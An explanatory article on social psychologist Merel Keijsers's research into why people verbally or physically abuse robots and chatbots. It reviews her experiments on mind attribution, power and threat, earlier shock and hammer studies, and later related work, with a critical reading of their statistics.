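# Merel Keijsers and Her Research on Robot Abuse

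## Who is Merel Keijsers, and how did she come to study robot abuse?

Merel Keijsers is a social psychologist who studies why people mistreat robots. She did her doctorate at the Human Interface Technology Laboratory (HIT Lab NZ) of the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, and then took a post in psychology at John Cabot University in Rome. Between 2018 and 2021, she and her co-authors published five papers on the abuse of robots and chatbots. The papers belong to human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots deal with each other, where "robot abuse" means physical or verbal mistreatment of a robot. Keijsers wanted to know whether people who insult or hit a robot go through the same mental steps as people who bully other people.

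### Training and posts

Keijsers came to robot research late, from a background in social psychology and statistics. The staff directory of John Cabot University lists a BA in social psychology from Utrecht University in 2011, with a minor in youth criminology, and two Utrecht master's degrees from 2016, one in social and health psychology and the other in methodology and statistics. She also worked on research projects about teenage motherhood, big data in education, and the use of virtual reality and vaping in anti-smoking campaigns.

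Keijsers says she never planned to study robot abuse. In a December 2021 interview, John Cabot University's *Wholesome Agent of Chaos*, she recalled that she started her bachelor's degree with the idea of becoming a child therapist, but disliked child psychology and majored in social psychology instead. Halfway through her master's she asked to add statistics. She then looked for a PhD topic and "stumbled upon the one on robot bullying". Her wording suggests that the topic was already on offer, which would fit the history of the laboratory she joined.

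The directory dates her doctorate to 2020. In May of that year, a university news item, the University of Canterbury's *NZ researchers lead new international book on Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), still described her as a PhD student. So did a television news report of 26 July, 1News' *Canterbury University study into robot mistreatment reveals key to better programming* (2020), which added that she had been studying robots for three years. That puts her start at about 2017. In the December 2021 interview, she was still in her first semester in Rome, so she probably started teaching there in the autumn of 2021. But she also said she had applied for the job when she was about to finish her PhD. This fits the directory's date if she finished late in 2020 and the move took most of a year. Alternatively, 2020 may be the year she submitted her thesis, with the examination continuing into 2021.

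Neither university's profile of her gives the thesis title, its exact date or her supervisors' names. Christoph Bartneck was probably a supervisor, since he was director of postgraduate studies at HIT Lab NZ, had published on robot abuse since 2005, and co-authored all five of her papers on the subject. This is an inference, because the news items from those years identify him only as her co-author.

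*Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024), a textbook she co-wrote with five others, lists her as an assistant professor of psychology at John Cabot. The university's directory gives no rank, so a later promotion is possible. She has stayed in the field. Her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Merel Keijsers*, includes a 2024 conference paper on whether the three main measures of anthropomorphism are valid and reliable. In October 2025, Bartneck announced a podcast episode he had made with her about politeness in robots (*New HRI Podcast Episode Available*, 2025). The programme notes, Bartneck's *The Case For Rude Robots*, describe her as an expert on robot bullying.

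### Bartneck's experiments with shocks and hammers

Bartneck has a background in industrial design and human-computer interaction. While at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, more than a decade before Keijsers arrived in Christchurch, he began to ask how far people would go in hurting a robot. He modeled this work on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience research. Milgram told volunteers to give a learner an electric shock for every mistake, each stronger than the last. The learner was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in increasing pain. Many volunteers continued to the highest setting because an experimenter told them to.

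In *Robot Abuse*, a paper for a workshop in Rome, Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (2005) put a robot in the learner's place. Bartneck and Hu (2008) described the experiment more fully in *Exploring the abuse of robots*. Each participant sat across a table from a robot that could make facial expressions and shake its arms, and tried to teach it 20 word combinations. After every shock, the participant had to raise the voltage by 15 volts. The robot's movements grew more violent as the voltage rose, and a synthesised voice begged the participant to stop and complained that the shocks hurt. If the participant wanted to give up, the experimenter urged them on, up to three times.

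All 20 participants went up to the maximum shock of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and his co-authors copied, 40 per cent did, and the average last shock was 315 volts.

The study tested the Media Equation, the thesis of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves that people treat computers and other media much as they treat people. Bartneck and his co-authors concluded that the thesis has a limit, since people have fewer qualms about abusing robots than about abusing humans. That difference is easy to believe, but its size is uncertain. The human comparison group was Milgram's own, from decades earlier and another country, and because everyone in the robot group reached the top of the scale, nobody can tell how much further they would have gone. Bartneck and Hu raised the second problem themselves. They also cited an experiment by Mel Slater and colleagues in which 17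 of 20 people gave the highest shock to a virtual character. So people may hold back less whenever they know that the victim is artificial, whether or not it is a robot.

For their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu wanted something harsher than electric shocks, so they gave participants hammers. Twenty-five design students each spent three minutes using a torch to guide a small crawling robot that steered towards light. In the "smart" condition both of the robot's light sensors were at full sensitivity, while in the "stupid" condition one was at the minimum, so the robot kept veering to one side. After every session, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then told the student to kill it at once, before it could pass on its genes to the next generation of robots.

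Participants hit the smart and stupid robots a different number of times, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .045). The level of damage did not differ significantly. Men and women broke the robots into different numbers of pieces, but the researchers added gender as a factor only after they noticed this pattern during the sessions, and adding it left groups of about six people. The group sizes in their table add up to 22, not 25. A camera fault lost the sound for two thirds of the participants, so the researchers could not measure how long people hesitated. They could not run more sessions because the participants had destroyed all the robots.

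These numbers are weak evidence, but the study design is a more important limitation for Keijsers's question. In both experiments, a person in authority ordered the abuse and kept insisting on it. The results therefore concern obedience at least as much as aggression, and they cannot explain why someone would attack a robot when nobody has told them to.

### Bullying or vandalism?

People do attack robots without being asked to. In 2014 hitchBOT, a talking robot that two researchers at Canadian universities had designed to hitchhike, crossed Canada. The following summer it set out across the United States, and after two weeks someone in Philadelphia tore it apart. In April 2017 police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man they accused of drunkenly knocking over a Knightscope K5, a wheeled security robot patrolling a car park. In a shopping centre in Osaka, groups of children blocked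 the way of the humanoid robot Robovie, called it names, and kicked and punched it.

Pericle Salvini and colleagues argued in *How safe are service robots in urban environments?* (2010) that mistreating a robot is better described as bullying than as vandalism, because people who do it respond to the robot as something social, unlike people who smash a bus shelter. Keijsers took up this point in her own papers.

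How well the word fits depends on what the attacker had in mind, and for most incidents nobody knows. The police never identified whoever wrecked hitchBOT. A drunk man who pushes over a K5 might do the same to a litter bin. The Osaka case is better evidence because researchers interviewed some of the children afterwards, and most described Robovie as more like a human than a machine. Psychologists also usually call behaviour bullying only when the bully has more power than the victim. A group of children seems to have more power than a robot that cannot hit back or walk away.

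### The ideas behind her hypothesis

Keijsers starts from the same observation as Salvini. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (Keijsers and Bartneck, 2018) opens with the claim that humans recognise robots as social agents and respond to them accordingly, sometimes even trying to bully them. In her interview with John Cabot University, she went further and said that everyone does this intuitively, including people who build robots for a living, and that knowing the robot is a machine does not stop them. She thinks appearance matters only up to a point. Her example was the title character of Pixar's *WALL·E*, who looks nothing like a person but has a strong social presence because of how he behaves.

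This seems to conflict with Bartneck's shock experiment, in which people treated a robot worse than Milgram's volunteers had treated a man. The two are compatible if people can have a real intuitive response that other considerations outweigh. Bartneck and Hu saw something like this in their participants, who showed compassion for the robot, but the experimenter's urging overrode it every time.

Anthropomorphism is the habit of ascribing human characteristics to non-human things, such as a temper to a car that won't start. A central part of it is mind attribution, the extent to which a person credits a robot with thinking and feeling. (Some of the papers call this mind perception.) *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) treats mind attribution as having two forms. Explicit mind attribution is a considered judgement, such as the answer a person gives when asked whether a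 robot can feel pain. Implicit mind attribution is a quick, automatic response to the robot's cues. Someone may sincerely deny that a robot has feelings and still wince when it cries out. Keijsers and colleagues note from earlier research that mind attribution influences what people consider acceptable to do to a robot.

The last idea comes from research on violence between people. Dehumanisation means seeing a victim as less able to think and feel, which makes the victim easier to hurt. Keijsers explained in the interview that people do this because they want to keep thinking well of themselves. Before they harm someone, they come to see that person as feeling less pain or deserving less protection from it.

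Her hypothesis follows from these ideas. If people see robots as social agents, aggression towards robots should follow the same psychological pattern as aggression towards humans, and the people who attribute the least mind to a robot should treat it worst. Keijsers readily admitted that this makes no logical sense. A robot has to seem somewhat human to be worth bullying, because people don't bully objects like desks. Yet it also has to seem unable to think or feel, or the bully will feel bad.

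Applying the idea of dehumanisation to robots raises a further difficulty. Someone who says a robot feels nothing may be right, whereas someone who dehumanises a person is wrong about the victim, and a low score on a mind attribution questionnaire doesn't distinguish the two. The order of events is also unclear. People might deny the robot a mind and then abuse it, or abuse it first and then deny it a mind to feel better. A correlation can't settle which came first, so it matters whether researchers can experimentally change how much mind people see in a robot and then observe what those people do to it.

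### Collaborators and the textbook

Friederike Eyssel, a professor of applied social psychology and gender research at Bielefeld University in Germany, co-wrote three of the five papers. Her interests include social robots, the reduction of prejudice and the sexual objectification of women. Objectification is close to dehumanisation because it involves treating a person as a thing. Keijsers studies the reverse case of robots, which people partly treat as human.

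Hussain Kazmi came from engineering. *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, by Keijsers, Kazmi, Eyssel and Bartneck, is the only abuse paper he co-wrote, and it lists his address at Enervalis, a Belgian energy software company. He also wrote a 2019 conference paper with Keijsers and Bartneck on sentiment analysis, software that scores how positive or negative a piece of text is. Such scoring is relevant to a project on verbal abuse, which has to rate what people type at a robot.

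Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel also wrote *Human–Robot Interaction: An Introduction* with Tony Belpaeme of Ghent University, Selma Šabanović of Indiana University and Takayuki Kanda of Kyoto University, who developed Robovie, the robot that the children in Osaka kicked. The six met in Westport, New Zealand, in January 2018 for a week-long "book sprint", probably less than a year into Keijsers's doctorate. Bartneck told the University of Canterbury that they had a first draft after five days. They revised it by e-mail and video call for about another year and a half. Cambridge University Press published the book in May 2020 and a second edition in 2024. The second edition has a new chapter on how people perceive robots, which covers anthropomorphism and ways to measure it. The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote what.

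### The five papers

Two of the papers carry double dates, because the *International Journal of Social Robotics* put them online before it assigned them to an issue.

- **2018:** *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, by Keijsers and Bartneck, is an experiment on verbal abuse of a virtual robot.
- **2019 (in print 2021):** *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, by Keijsers, Kazmi, Eyssel and Bartneck, is an experiment on how harshly people punish a robot, either physically present or virtual.
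- **2020:** Bartneck and Keijsers's *The morality of abusing a robot* compares people's judgements of video clips in which the victim is a human or a robot.
- **2021:** *What's to bullying a bot?*, by Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck, analyses 283 conversations between users and the chatbot Cleverbot.
- **2021 (in print 2022):** *Pay Them No Mind*, by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, examines how explicit and implicit mind attribution bear on a robot's right to protection from abuse.

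## Are people crueller to a robot they think has no mind?

Research on violence between people has found that those in a position of power tend to dehumanise others more. Keijsers's hypothesis therefore includes a further step, that putting someone in charge of a robot should make them attribute less mind to it and so treat it worse. She tested this in two experiments, and power had no measurable effect on mind attribution in either. Low mind attribution was associated with harsher treatment, but only among some participants.

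### Insulting a virtual robot

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, Keijsers and Bartneck ran an online experiment that measured verbal abuse of a virtual robot. Some participants first received a power prime, a task or message meant to make people feel powerful. The researchers also varied how humanlike the robot was.

Participants who attributed less mind to the robot gave more aggressive responses. Priming participants with power did not change how much mind they attributed to the robot, and its effect on abuse was the opposite of what was expected. The less humanlike robot received significantly less abuse from primed participants. How humanlike the robot was did not predict abuse by itself.

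Mind attribution predicted abuse in every condition except the one where people met the less humanlike robot without any prime. This exception is awkward because people who come across a security robot in a car park haven't been primed either, and most such robots look like machines.

Keijsers and Bartneck concluded that people dehumanise robots, and that this is associated with aggression, as it is between humans. They argued that it must differ from the dehumanisation of people, because power does not cause it. They also thought it was more than a lack of anthropomorphism, because the robot's humanlikeness did not predict abuse. The results support only the weaker claim that people who rated the robot's mind lower were ruder to it. Calling this dehumanisation suggests that they had come to see less mind in the robot than they otherwise would have. The power prime was meant to cause that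 change, but it didn't.

### Why the next experiment added threat

In *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, Keijsers, Kazmi and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why power had made people gentler. Earlier research had found that meeting a robot makes people think of threats. Some are practical, such as losing their jobs. Others are about human identity, such as what is still special about being human if a robot can do everything a human can. Feeling threatened can make people aggressive, and feeling powerful can make them less sensitive to threats. So perhaps the power prime had calmed people who would otherwise have felt threatened by the robot.

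This was a guess made after the fact, so the new experiment varied power and threat separately. It also compared the virtual robot with an embodied one (a physical robot in the room). People are more likely to bully others online, where nobody can see them, so the earlier results might not have applied to a real machine.

The researchers expected the mildest punishments from people who felt powerful and unthreatened, and the harshest from people who felt powerless and threatened. They thought people would punish the virtual robot more than the physical one. They also predicted that people who attributed more mind to the robot would punish it less, and that this link would be strongest when people felt threatened and weaker when they felt powerful.

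### Punishing a robot for its mistakes

The robot was a Nao, a humanoid a little under 60 cm tall with a childlike voice. In the online group, 143 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, interacted with an animated Nao on a website. In the laboratory group, 74 people recruited mainly through campus posters and student Facebook pages sat at a table with a physical Nao.

All participants first watched a neutral two-minute video about robots. Half saw another 20 seconds, in which the narrator raised the worry that robots would replace human workers and mentioned that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had warned against unrestricted AI development.

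Participants then helped the robot learn to recognise emotions in pictures of faces. Teachers decided for themselves which of five emotions a face showed, while assistants were given the "correct" answer and had to go along with it even if they disagreed. The instructions reminded assistants of this in every round. After the robot guessed, participants gave it feedback by setting its energy supply from 0 to 100, having learned that low energy was negative feedback. There were three practice rounds and ten real ones.

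The researchers chose in advance which faces the robot would get wrong. When the physical robot worked with a teacher, its program first registered the teacher's choice and then picked a different emotion. After a mistake, the robot lowered its head and said something like "Ah, silly me!" As its energy fell, its lights dimmed and its speech became slower and more slurred. Each person's punishment score was the average energy they gave the robot after wrong answers, so a lower score meant a harsher punishment.

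At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about the robot's mind, their own sense of power and how threatening they found robots in general. The power questionnaire was a manipulation check, used to test whether the teacher role made people feel more powerful than the assistant role. On a scale from 0 to 1, teachers averaged .87 and assistants .77. The difference was statistically significant, but the assistants still felt fairly powerful. Among people who met the physical robot and saw no warning, teachers scored .84 and assistants .83.

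Teachers and assistants did not differ in how much mind they attributed to the robot. Two experiments had now manipulated power in different ways, and neither found that it lowered mind attribution. The second result is less informative than it looks because the two roles differed only slightly in power, and a person with no say at all over the robot might have answered differently.

### How mind attribution related to punishment

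Keijsers and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the energy of the punishments rose or fell as mind attribution increased. They scaled mind attribution to a range of 1 and let its slope differ by role and by video.

For assistants who saw no warning, the slope was 39.82. The model predicts that an assistant who scored 0.1 higher on mind attribution than another gave the robot about 4 points more energy after a mistake. More energy is a milder punishment, so this result fits the hypothesis. The warning changed the slope by −67.44, to −27.62. For assistants who saw the warning, the model therefore predicts about 2.8 points less energy for a score 0.1 higher.

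Being a teacher changed the slope by −52.86, so for teachers without the warning it was 39.82 − 52.86 = −13.04. For teachers who saw the warning, the slope was practically flat at 0.16, after including the separate changes for being a teacher and for seeing the warning, plus a further 80.64 for the two together.

| Role | Video | Slope | Change in energy when mind attribution rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
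| Assistant | No warning | 39.82 | +4.0 |
| Assistant | Warning | −27.62 | −2.8 |
| Teacher | No warning | −13.04 | −1.3 |
| Teacher | Warning | 0.16 | 0.0 |

Only one of the four groups behaved as the hypothesis predicts. The effects are also modest compared with the spread in punishment scores, which had standard deviations of 13 to 28 points, depending on the group. In most groups the standard deviation of mind attribution was about 0.2, and a difference of that size corresponds to 8 points of energy for assistants without the warning and 5.5 points in the other direction for assistants with it. No significant effect involved both mind attribution and the robot's body, so these slopes apply to both the virtual and the physical robot.

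The four slopes are reported precisely, but the statistical evidence for them is less firm. The slope of 39.82 has a p-value of .05 and the change for teachers has one of .051, so both are right at the conventional limit for significance. The evidence that the warning made a difference is stronger, at p = .01, but that p-value is for the gap between 39.82 and −27.62. Keijsers and colleagues report no separate test of whether −27.62 differs from zero. It is therefore fairly clear that the warning removed the expected pattern among assistants, but much less clear that the warning reversed it.

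The researchers also started with a model of 15 effects, dropped those that were not significant and fitted a smaller model to the same data. This tends to make the remaining effects look more certain than they are. The 217 participants were split across four combinations of role and video, so each slope was estimated from only about 54 people.

Another problem is that the researchers measured mind attribution instead of manipulating it, and did so after the task. By then, participants who kept cutting the robot's energy had spent the session with a dim, slurring machine, so their harsh punishment could have led them to rate its mind lower. This would produce a positive slope even if people's views of the robot's mind had no influence on how they treated it, although it cannot explain why only one group had such a slope. The paper's results section rightly warns against inferring any causal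 relationship between the two, but its abstract states that mind attribution "increased aggression" in the threat condition.

The relevance of mind attribution has been replicated, as Keijsers and colleagues hold, but only in a loose sense. In the 2018 experiment, mind attribution predicted abuse among people with the power prime, and the one condition where it did not predict it had no prime. In the 2019 experiment, the expected link was missing among the teachers, who were supposed to feel powerful. The experiments compared different groups (a power prime with no prime in 2018, teachers with subordinates in 2019), and a link can weaken but remain statistically significant. Still, nobody could predict from these results whether power will strengthen or weaken the link in a third experiment.

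### A warning that did not make people feel threatened

The researchers explain the reversal by arguing that threat works differently with robots. People who feel more threatened by a human group tend to attribute less mind to it. With robots, however, people usually fear that AI will become too intelligent. A robot that seems smarter would be more capable of overthrowing people, so someone who feels threatened has more reason to treat it harshly.

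The manipulation check counts against this idea. Average threat scores lay between .46 and .53 in all eight groups, and people who had seen the warning did not score significantly higher than people who hadn't. Keijsers and colleagues accept that feelings of threat cannot account for the differences in behaviour, and they renamed the threat manipulation a "threat reminder". They also considered whether the mention of Musk and Hawking had made people think of authority or science, but thought it unlikely that two passing references would have an effect when an explicit list of dangers had none.

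They thought it more plausible that the warning was too abstract, or the questionnaire too coarse. Earlier studies that made people feel threatened had shown them robots outperforming humans or refusing commands. The 20 extra seconds dealt with robots in general, and a small Nao seems unlikely to take over the workforce. Any alarm participants felt at the start could also have worn off by the time they answered the threat questions, after 13 rounds with a childlike robot that apologised for its mistakes.

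Data like the researchers' could test this explanation, because their questionnaire asked about both the robot's capacity to think and its capacity to feel. If people punish a clever robot because it might overthrow them, the reversal should appear in the items about thinking and not in those about emotion. The published analysis combines both sets of items into one score.

The failed check also affects the 2018 result. The experiment was meant to test whether power makes people gentler by protecting them from a sense of threat, but the video did not produce a sense of threat, so that question is still open.

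### Physical and virtual robots

Participants were generally kinder to the physical robot, as the average energy they gave it after a mistake shows.

| Role and video | Virtual robot | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no warning | 38.7 | 51.9 |
| Teacher, warning | 47.4 | 50.3 |
| Assistant, no warning | 43.5 | 54.3 |
| Assistant, warning | 37.5 | 59.1 |

For teachers who saw the warning, the difference almost disappeared. Assistants who saw it were the harshest group with the virtual robot, as predicted, but the mildest with the physical one. The researchers expected teachers who hadn't seen the warning to be the mildest, but these teachers were nearly as harsh with the virtual robot as the assistants who had seen it.

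Keijsers and colleagues write that the warning raised the energy teachers gave the virtual robot by 16.50 points and lowered the energy they gave the physical robot by 9.19 points. Both figures are too large because they come from the regression's interaction terms, which measure how differently the warning affected teachers and assistants. In the plain averages, teachers who saw the warning gave the virtual robot 8.7 points more energy than teachers who didn't, and the physical robot 1.6 points less.

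The researchers explain the pattern by citing studies in which contact with a stereotyped group, or with a robot, improved people's attitudes. The warning may have brought to mind negative ideas about robots, and a few minutes with a real Nao may then have softened them. Powerful people rely more on stereotypes, so the contact may have influenced the teachers less. Earlier work gives each step some support, but the explanation again assumes a reaction to the warning that the questionnaire did not detect.

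A simpler difficulty is that the people who met the physical robot differed from the online group in much more than the robot. They averaged about 28 years old, against 40 online. They were in a university laboratory in New Zealand, while 97 per cent of the online group lived in the United States. They received a NZ$10 voucher instead of about one US dollar, and an experimenter greeted them before leaving the room. Any of these differences might have made people milder, and being in a laboratory seems especially likely to have done so, since people behave worse online.

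The researchers checked age within the online group and found no relation to punishment. They could not check it in the laboratory group because they had forgotten to ask for age and gender at the time, and only 77 per cent replied to a later e-mail. They also noticed that the furniture in the virtual robot's room might have made the robot look as big as a person. To isolate the effect of a physical body, they would have needed to bring everyone into the laboratory and show half of them the Nao on a screen.

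### Punishment or feedback?

The experiment also depends on whether cutting a robot's energy counts as aggression. Participants had to set the energy after every answer and were told to use a low setting to signal a mistake. Keijsers and colleagues do not treat the raw scores as a measure of aggression, but they argue that differences between conditions should still show how justified people felt in being aggressive. They also say that the results do not apply directly to abuse, which involves a power imbalance, an intention to hurt or humiliate, and too little provocation to justify the behaviour.

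In other experiments, the punishment is losing money or points, but the researchers chose energy because a robot has no use for money. Participants may not care whether a robot can use money. Dolan (2026) reported in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* that, in experiments with more than 6,000 people, participants gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans.

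How harshly people punish a robot may also depend on how sure they are that it made a mistake. Keijsers's team chose faces with ambiguous expressions and did not test them beforehand. Participants in both roles complained afterwards that the emotions were not obvious and that the robot's guess could have been right. The researchers acknowledge that teachers, who had picked the answer themselves, might have been more convinced of it than assistants. If so, some of the difference between the roles would reflect confidence in the answer rather than power.

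A later experiment at Utrecht University makes this worry more serious. In *The Influence of Perceived Gender on Robot Abuse*, Bagchi (2023) had 64 people reward and punish a physical robot that solved equations and recognised emotions. The robot looked either male or female. Bagchi expected people to punish the female robot more harshly, but found no significant difference in punishment or mind attribution. A small gender bias could easily have gone unnoticed with so few participants.

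The task did make a difference, as participants punished both versions of the robot significantly less when it was recognising emotions than when it was solving equations. Bagchi and the thesis supervisor, Maartje de Graaf, titled a 2026 journal article on gender and robot abuse *Task context matters*. One possible reason is that it is harder to be sure a robot has misread a face than that it has got an equation wrong. Another is that people expect a machine to be good at arithmetic and forgive it for being bad at emotions. Asking participants how certain they were of each answer, and how well they had expected the robot to do, would help to separate these explanations.

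## Does seeming human or having a mind protect a machine from abuse?

Keijsers admits it is odd that a robot has to seem both human and mindless before people bully it. In her 2021 interview with John Cabot University, she suggested that a robot first has to be humanlike enough, or "close enough to be bullied", and that among the people who meet such a robot, those who think it has the least thought and emotion then tend to become the most aggressive.

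This removes the contradiction, because the first half compares different machines and the second compares people facing the same machine. But designers still have a problem, because making a robot more humanlike could turn it into a target or lead people to see more mind in it and treat it better. Keijsers's experiments on mind attribution gave some support to the claim about people and little to the claim about machines. Her evidence that humanlikeness matters came from a chatbot.

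### Insults and sexual comments to Cleverbot

*What's to bullying a bot?*, by Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, found that users made aggressive remarks and sexual comments to Cleverbot more often when it appeared more humanlike. Cleverbot is a web chatbot that draws its replies from what earlier users have typed. The researchers collected 283 of its conversations, counted both kinds of remark, and assessed how humanlike the chatbot's behaviour appeared. They probably combined automatic counts with ratings by hand, since the study cites a program that counts words by category and a guide to measuring agreement between coders.

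Unlike the people in Bartneck's shock experiment, these users had no experimenter urging them on. But the researchers could not control how humanlike Cleverbot was, and they warn that their results cannot establish a cause.

The causation could run the other way, with abuse making the chatbot seem humanlike. If a user insults Cleverbot, it may answer with something a person once typed in reply to an insult, and an angry retort that fits the conversation looks very human. Something else could also increase both the abuse and how humanlike the chatbot seems. A user who gets absorbed in the conversation may write more and stay longer, which gives the program more to respond to and the user more opportunities to swear.

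Users also differ in how abusive they are before a chatbot has done anything. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations that people had with 25 language models in 2023. Users harassed the least abused model in 0.54 per cent of conversations and the most abused one in 7.21 per cent. Most of the variation between models already appeared in users' first messages, so it had more to do with who used each model than with how the model behaved. Cleverbot's users had all chosen the same program, but some presumably came to abuse it and others to chat.

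The same audit suggests that counts of offensive language may overstate abuse. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that moderation software had flagged as harassment or hate but their own list of hostile phrases had missed. Only 8 per cent were aimed at the chatbot, and most of the others asked it to write something offensive. A sexual comment to Cleverbot may likewise be an insult, a joke or a flirtation, and only the insult is clearly abuse.

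An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers decide which chatbot each person uses. In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) had 175 people use either a humanlike chatbot or a non-humanlike one. Neither chatbot made errors, and neither led to more frustration or aggression than the other. In a second experiment with 201 people, both chatbots made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors drove aggression, especially among impulsive people.

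Perceived humanness directly increased people's frustration with the errors, but it also made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. Frustrated people were less likely to use highly offensive words when the chatbot seemed more human.

The Cleverbot result is hard to explain by frustration alone. Cleverbot presumably seemed least humanlike when its replies made no sense, so if frustration drove the abuse, users should have been rudest then, but they were not. Perhaps many users were abusing it for fun. Or perhaps an error is more annoying from a chatbot that has seemed human until then, which would fit the direct effect that Brendel and colleagues found.

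### Telling people that a robot has a mind

Researchers can also change what people believe about a robot without changing the robot, as Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel did in the two experiments of *Pay Them No Mind*. In the first, 193 people from Mechanical Turk read a description of a robot and then an account of someone mistreating it. One description gave the robot a personality and emotions, and said it had been "very excited and a little nervous" about its first experiment. The other attributed much the same abilities to programming and said that, as a robot, it had felt neither excited nor nervous.

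The person mistreated the robot in one of four ways. They played around with its energy supply, abused it verbally, kept all of a reward that the robot had proposed to share, or switched it off after it had asked to stay in sleep mode. The robot then did nothing, responded without emotion, or responded emotionally.

The researchers used the descriptions to change explicit mind attribution and the emotional response to change implicit mind attribution. They included the unemotional response because any protest might remind readers that mistreatment is wrong, even if it didn't make them see a mind in the robot.

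Participants then answered five questions about how strongly they condemned the mistreatment, each on a seven-point scale.

| Robot's response | Described as having no mind | Described as having a mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.71 | 3.02 |
| Unemotional | 3.01 | 3.39 |
| Emotional | 3.16 | 3.42 |

Overall, condemnation averaged 3.27 when the description gave the robot a mind and 2.96 when it did not (p = .034), a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, every group's average was below the midpoint, so even people who read about a proud and nervous robot did not object very strongly.

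The effect of the robot's response is less clear. The overall test was just significant (p = .049), but no two responses differed significantly from each other. The difference between no response (2.86) and an emotional response (3.29) came closest to significance (p = .056). The table also shows little difference between the emotional and unemotional responses, so emotion may not explain the effect. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that any protest might imply that the robot is aware of its surroundings, or that participants may have disapproved of someone who ignored a request. They could not tell which, because they did not measure how much mind participants attributed to the robot.

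The groups also differed in age. People who read about a mindless robot that did not respond were about 50 on average, while the other groups averaged between 38 and 42. This older group condemned the mistreatment least. Age was not significantly related to condemnation, but the researchers forgot to ask the first 66 participants their age. Both main results were so close to the significance threshold that even a small influence of age could matter.

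### Choosing a review for Vector

It is easy to disapprove of mistreatment in a written story, so in the second experiment 67 people on campus met a real robot and had a chance to belittle it. Vector is a companion robot about 9 cm long that drives around by itself, chirps, and makes facial expressions with its eyes. Participants first read either that Vector could think and feel or that it could not. They then spent ten minutes alone with it, practising a list of commands and actions. Some were friendly, such as stroking its back, but participants also had to call it a bad robot, hold it in the air, and turn it upside down and shake it.

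Afterwards, participants chose one of four reviews to display next to Vector at the laboratory's open day. The researchers had adapted the reviews from real ones on shopping sites and technology blogs. Through three rounds of testing, they found two pairs of reviews that people rated as equally positive and informative, but not equally condescending. One of the condescending reviews says of Vector, "He knows he's just a silly little robot." Its counterpart calls Vector reasonably good and mentions its limited range. The researchers counted choosing a condescending review as publicly humiliating the robot.

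People who had read that Vector could think and feel condemned its mistreatment more strongly than those who had not. They averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale, against 3.57 for the others, a difference of about half a standard deviation (p = .042, d = 0.51). But the description had no detectable effect on which kind of review people chose (p = .262). Keijsers and colleagues concluded that making a robot appear to have a mind does not seem to discourage bullying.

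That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The experiment found no effect, but it was too small to reliably detect anything except a very large one. By a rough calculation, with 33 or 34 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as half of one group choosing a condescending review and about a fifth of the other. It would probably have missed the effect of a description that persuaded one in ten people to be kinder.

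The description may also have been too weak. In a pilot study, 51 people read one of the two versions and rated the robot's capacity for 18 mental states on a five-point scale. The average rating was 1.90 for the version without a mind and 2.64 for the version with one, a clear increase but still on the "incapable" side of the scale. So the experiment compared people who thought Vector had almost no mind with people who thought it had slightly more, and did not test how people treat a robot they believe can suffer.

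The reviews are an even bigger problem. The researchers acknowledge that the measure was subtle and that someone could choose a condescending review without meaning to humiliate Vector, whereas bullying requires an intention to hurt. In the pilot, raters scored the reviews on a five-point scale where lower scores meant more condescending. The "silly little robot" review scored 2.29 and its counterpart 3.54. In the second pair, the condescending review scored 3.15, slightly on the "not condescending" side of the midpoint, and its counterpart scored 3.71. That condescending review describes Vector as "not the brightest" but also as adorable and really cute, which is how many people talk about a pet.

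This may explain a strange result in the paper. In an unplanned analysis, people who condemned mistreatment more were also more likely to choose a condescending review. Each extra point of condemnation multiplied the odds of choosing one by 3.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.45 to 7.73. If someone had an even chance of choosing one, a person one point higher on the scale would have about a 76 per cent chance.

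Taken at face value, this means that the people who most wanted to protect Vector were the most eager to humiliate it. A simpler explanation is that people who grew fond of Vector condemned shaking it and also liked the review that called it adorable, while those who cared less chose the drier review about its range. The researchers could check this by comparing condemnation scores for each of the four reviews, but the paper reports only the combined result. Another possible cause is that participants chose a review before answering the condemnation questions, so some may have felt guilty about their choice and compensated by sounding protective.

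Keijsers and colleagues' own explanation, which also involves pets, is that people may think a robot deserves protection from harm without thinking it deserves respect. They cite a study in which children thought it wrong to crush a social robot or lock it away, but mostly did not mind someone owning and selling it. If their explanation is right, the two measures in the Vector experiment concerned different things, and a description could change one without changing the other.

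The experiment shows that researchers cannot assume people who condemn abuse will refrain from it. Much of the later work still measures only reactions to abuse by others. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, for example, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of robots being mistreated and measured their anger and the social distance they wanted to keep.

### Robots that object

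In the Vector experiment, people read about the robot's mind before they met it. A robot might have more influence if it objects just as someone is about to act. Keijsers and her co-authors cite studies on this point that seem to conflict, partly because of how they summarise them.

*How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) studied whether a robot can talk people out of a command. After a Nao robot built a tower, participants had to order it to knock the tower down. They were less likely to insist when the robot protested emotionally than when it stayed silent. A follow-up, *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), compared a humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one. The initial results showed no significant difference in how people treated the two. This fits Keijsers's view that a robot's social presence depends more on its behaviour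 than on its looks.

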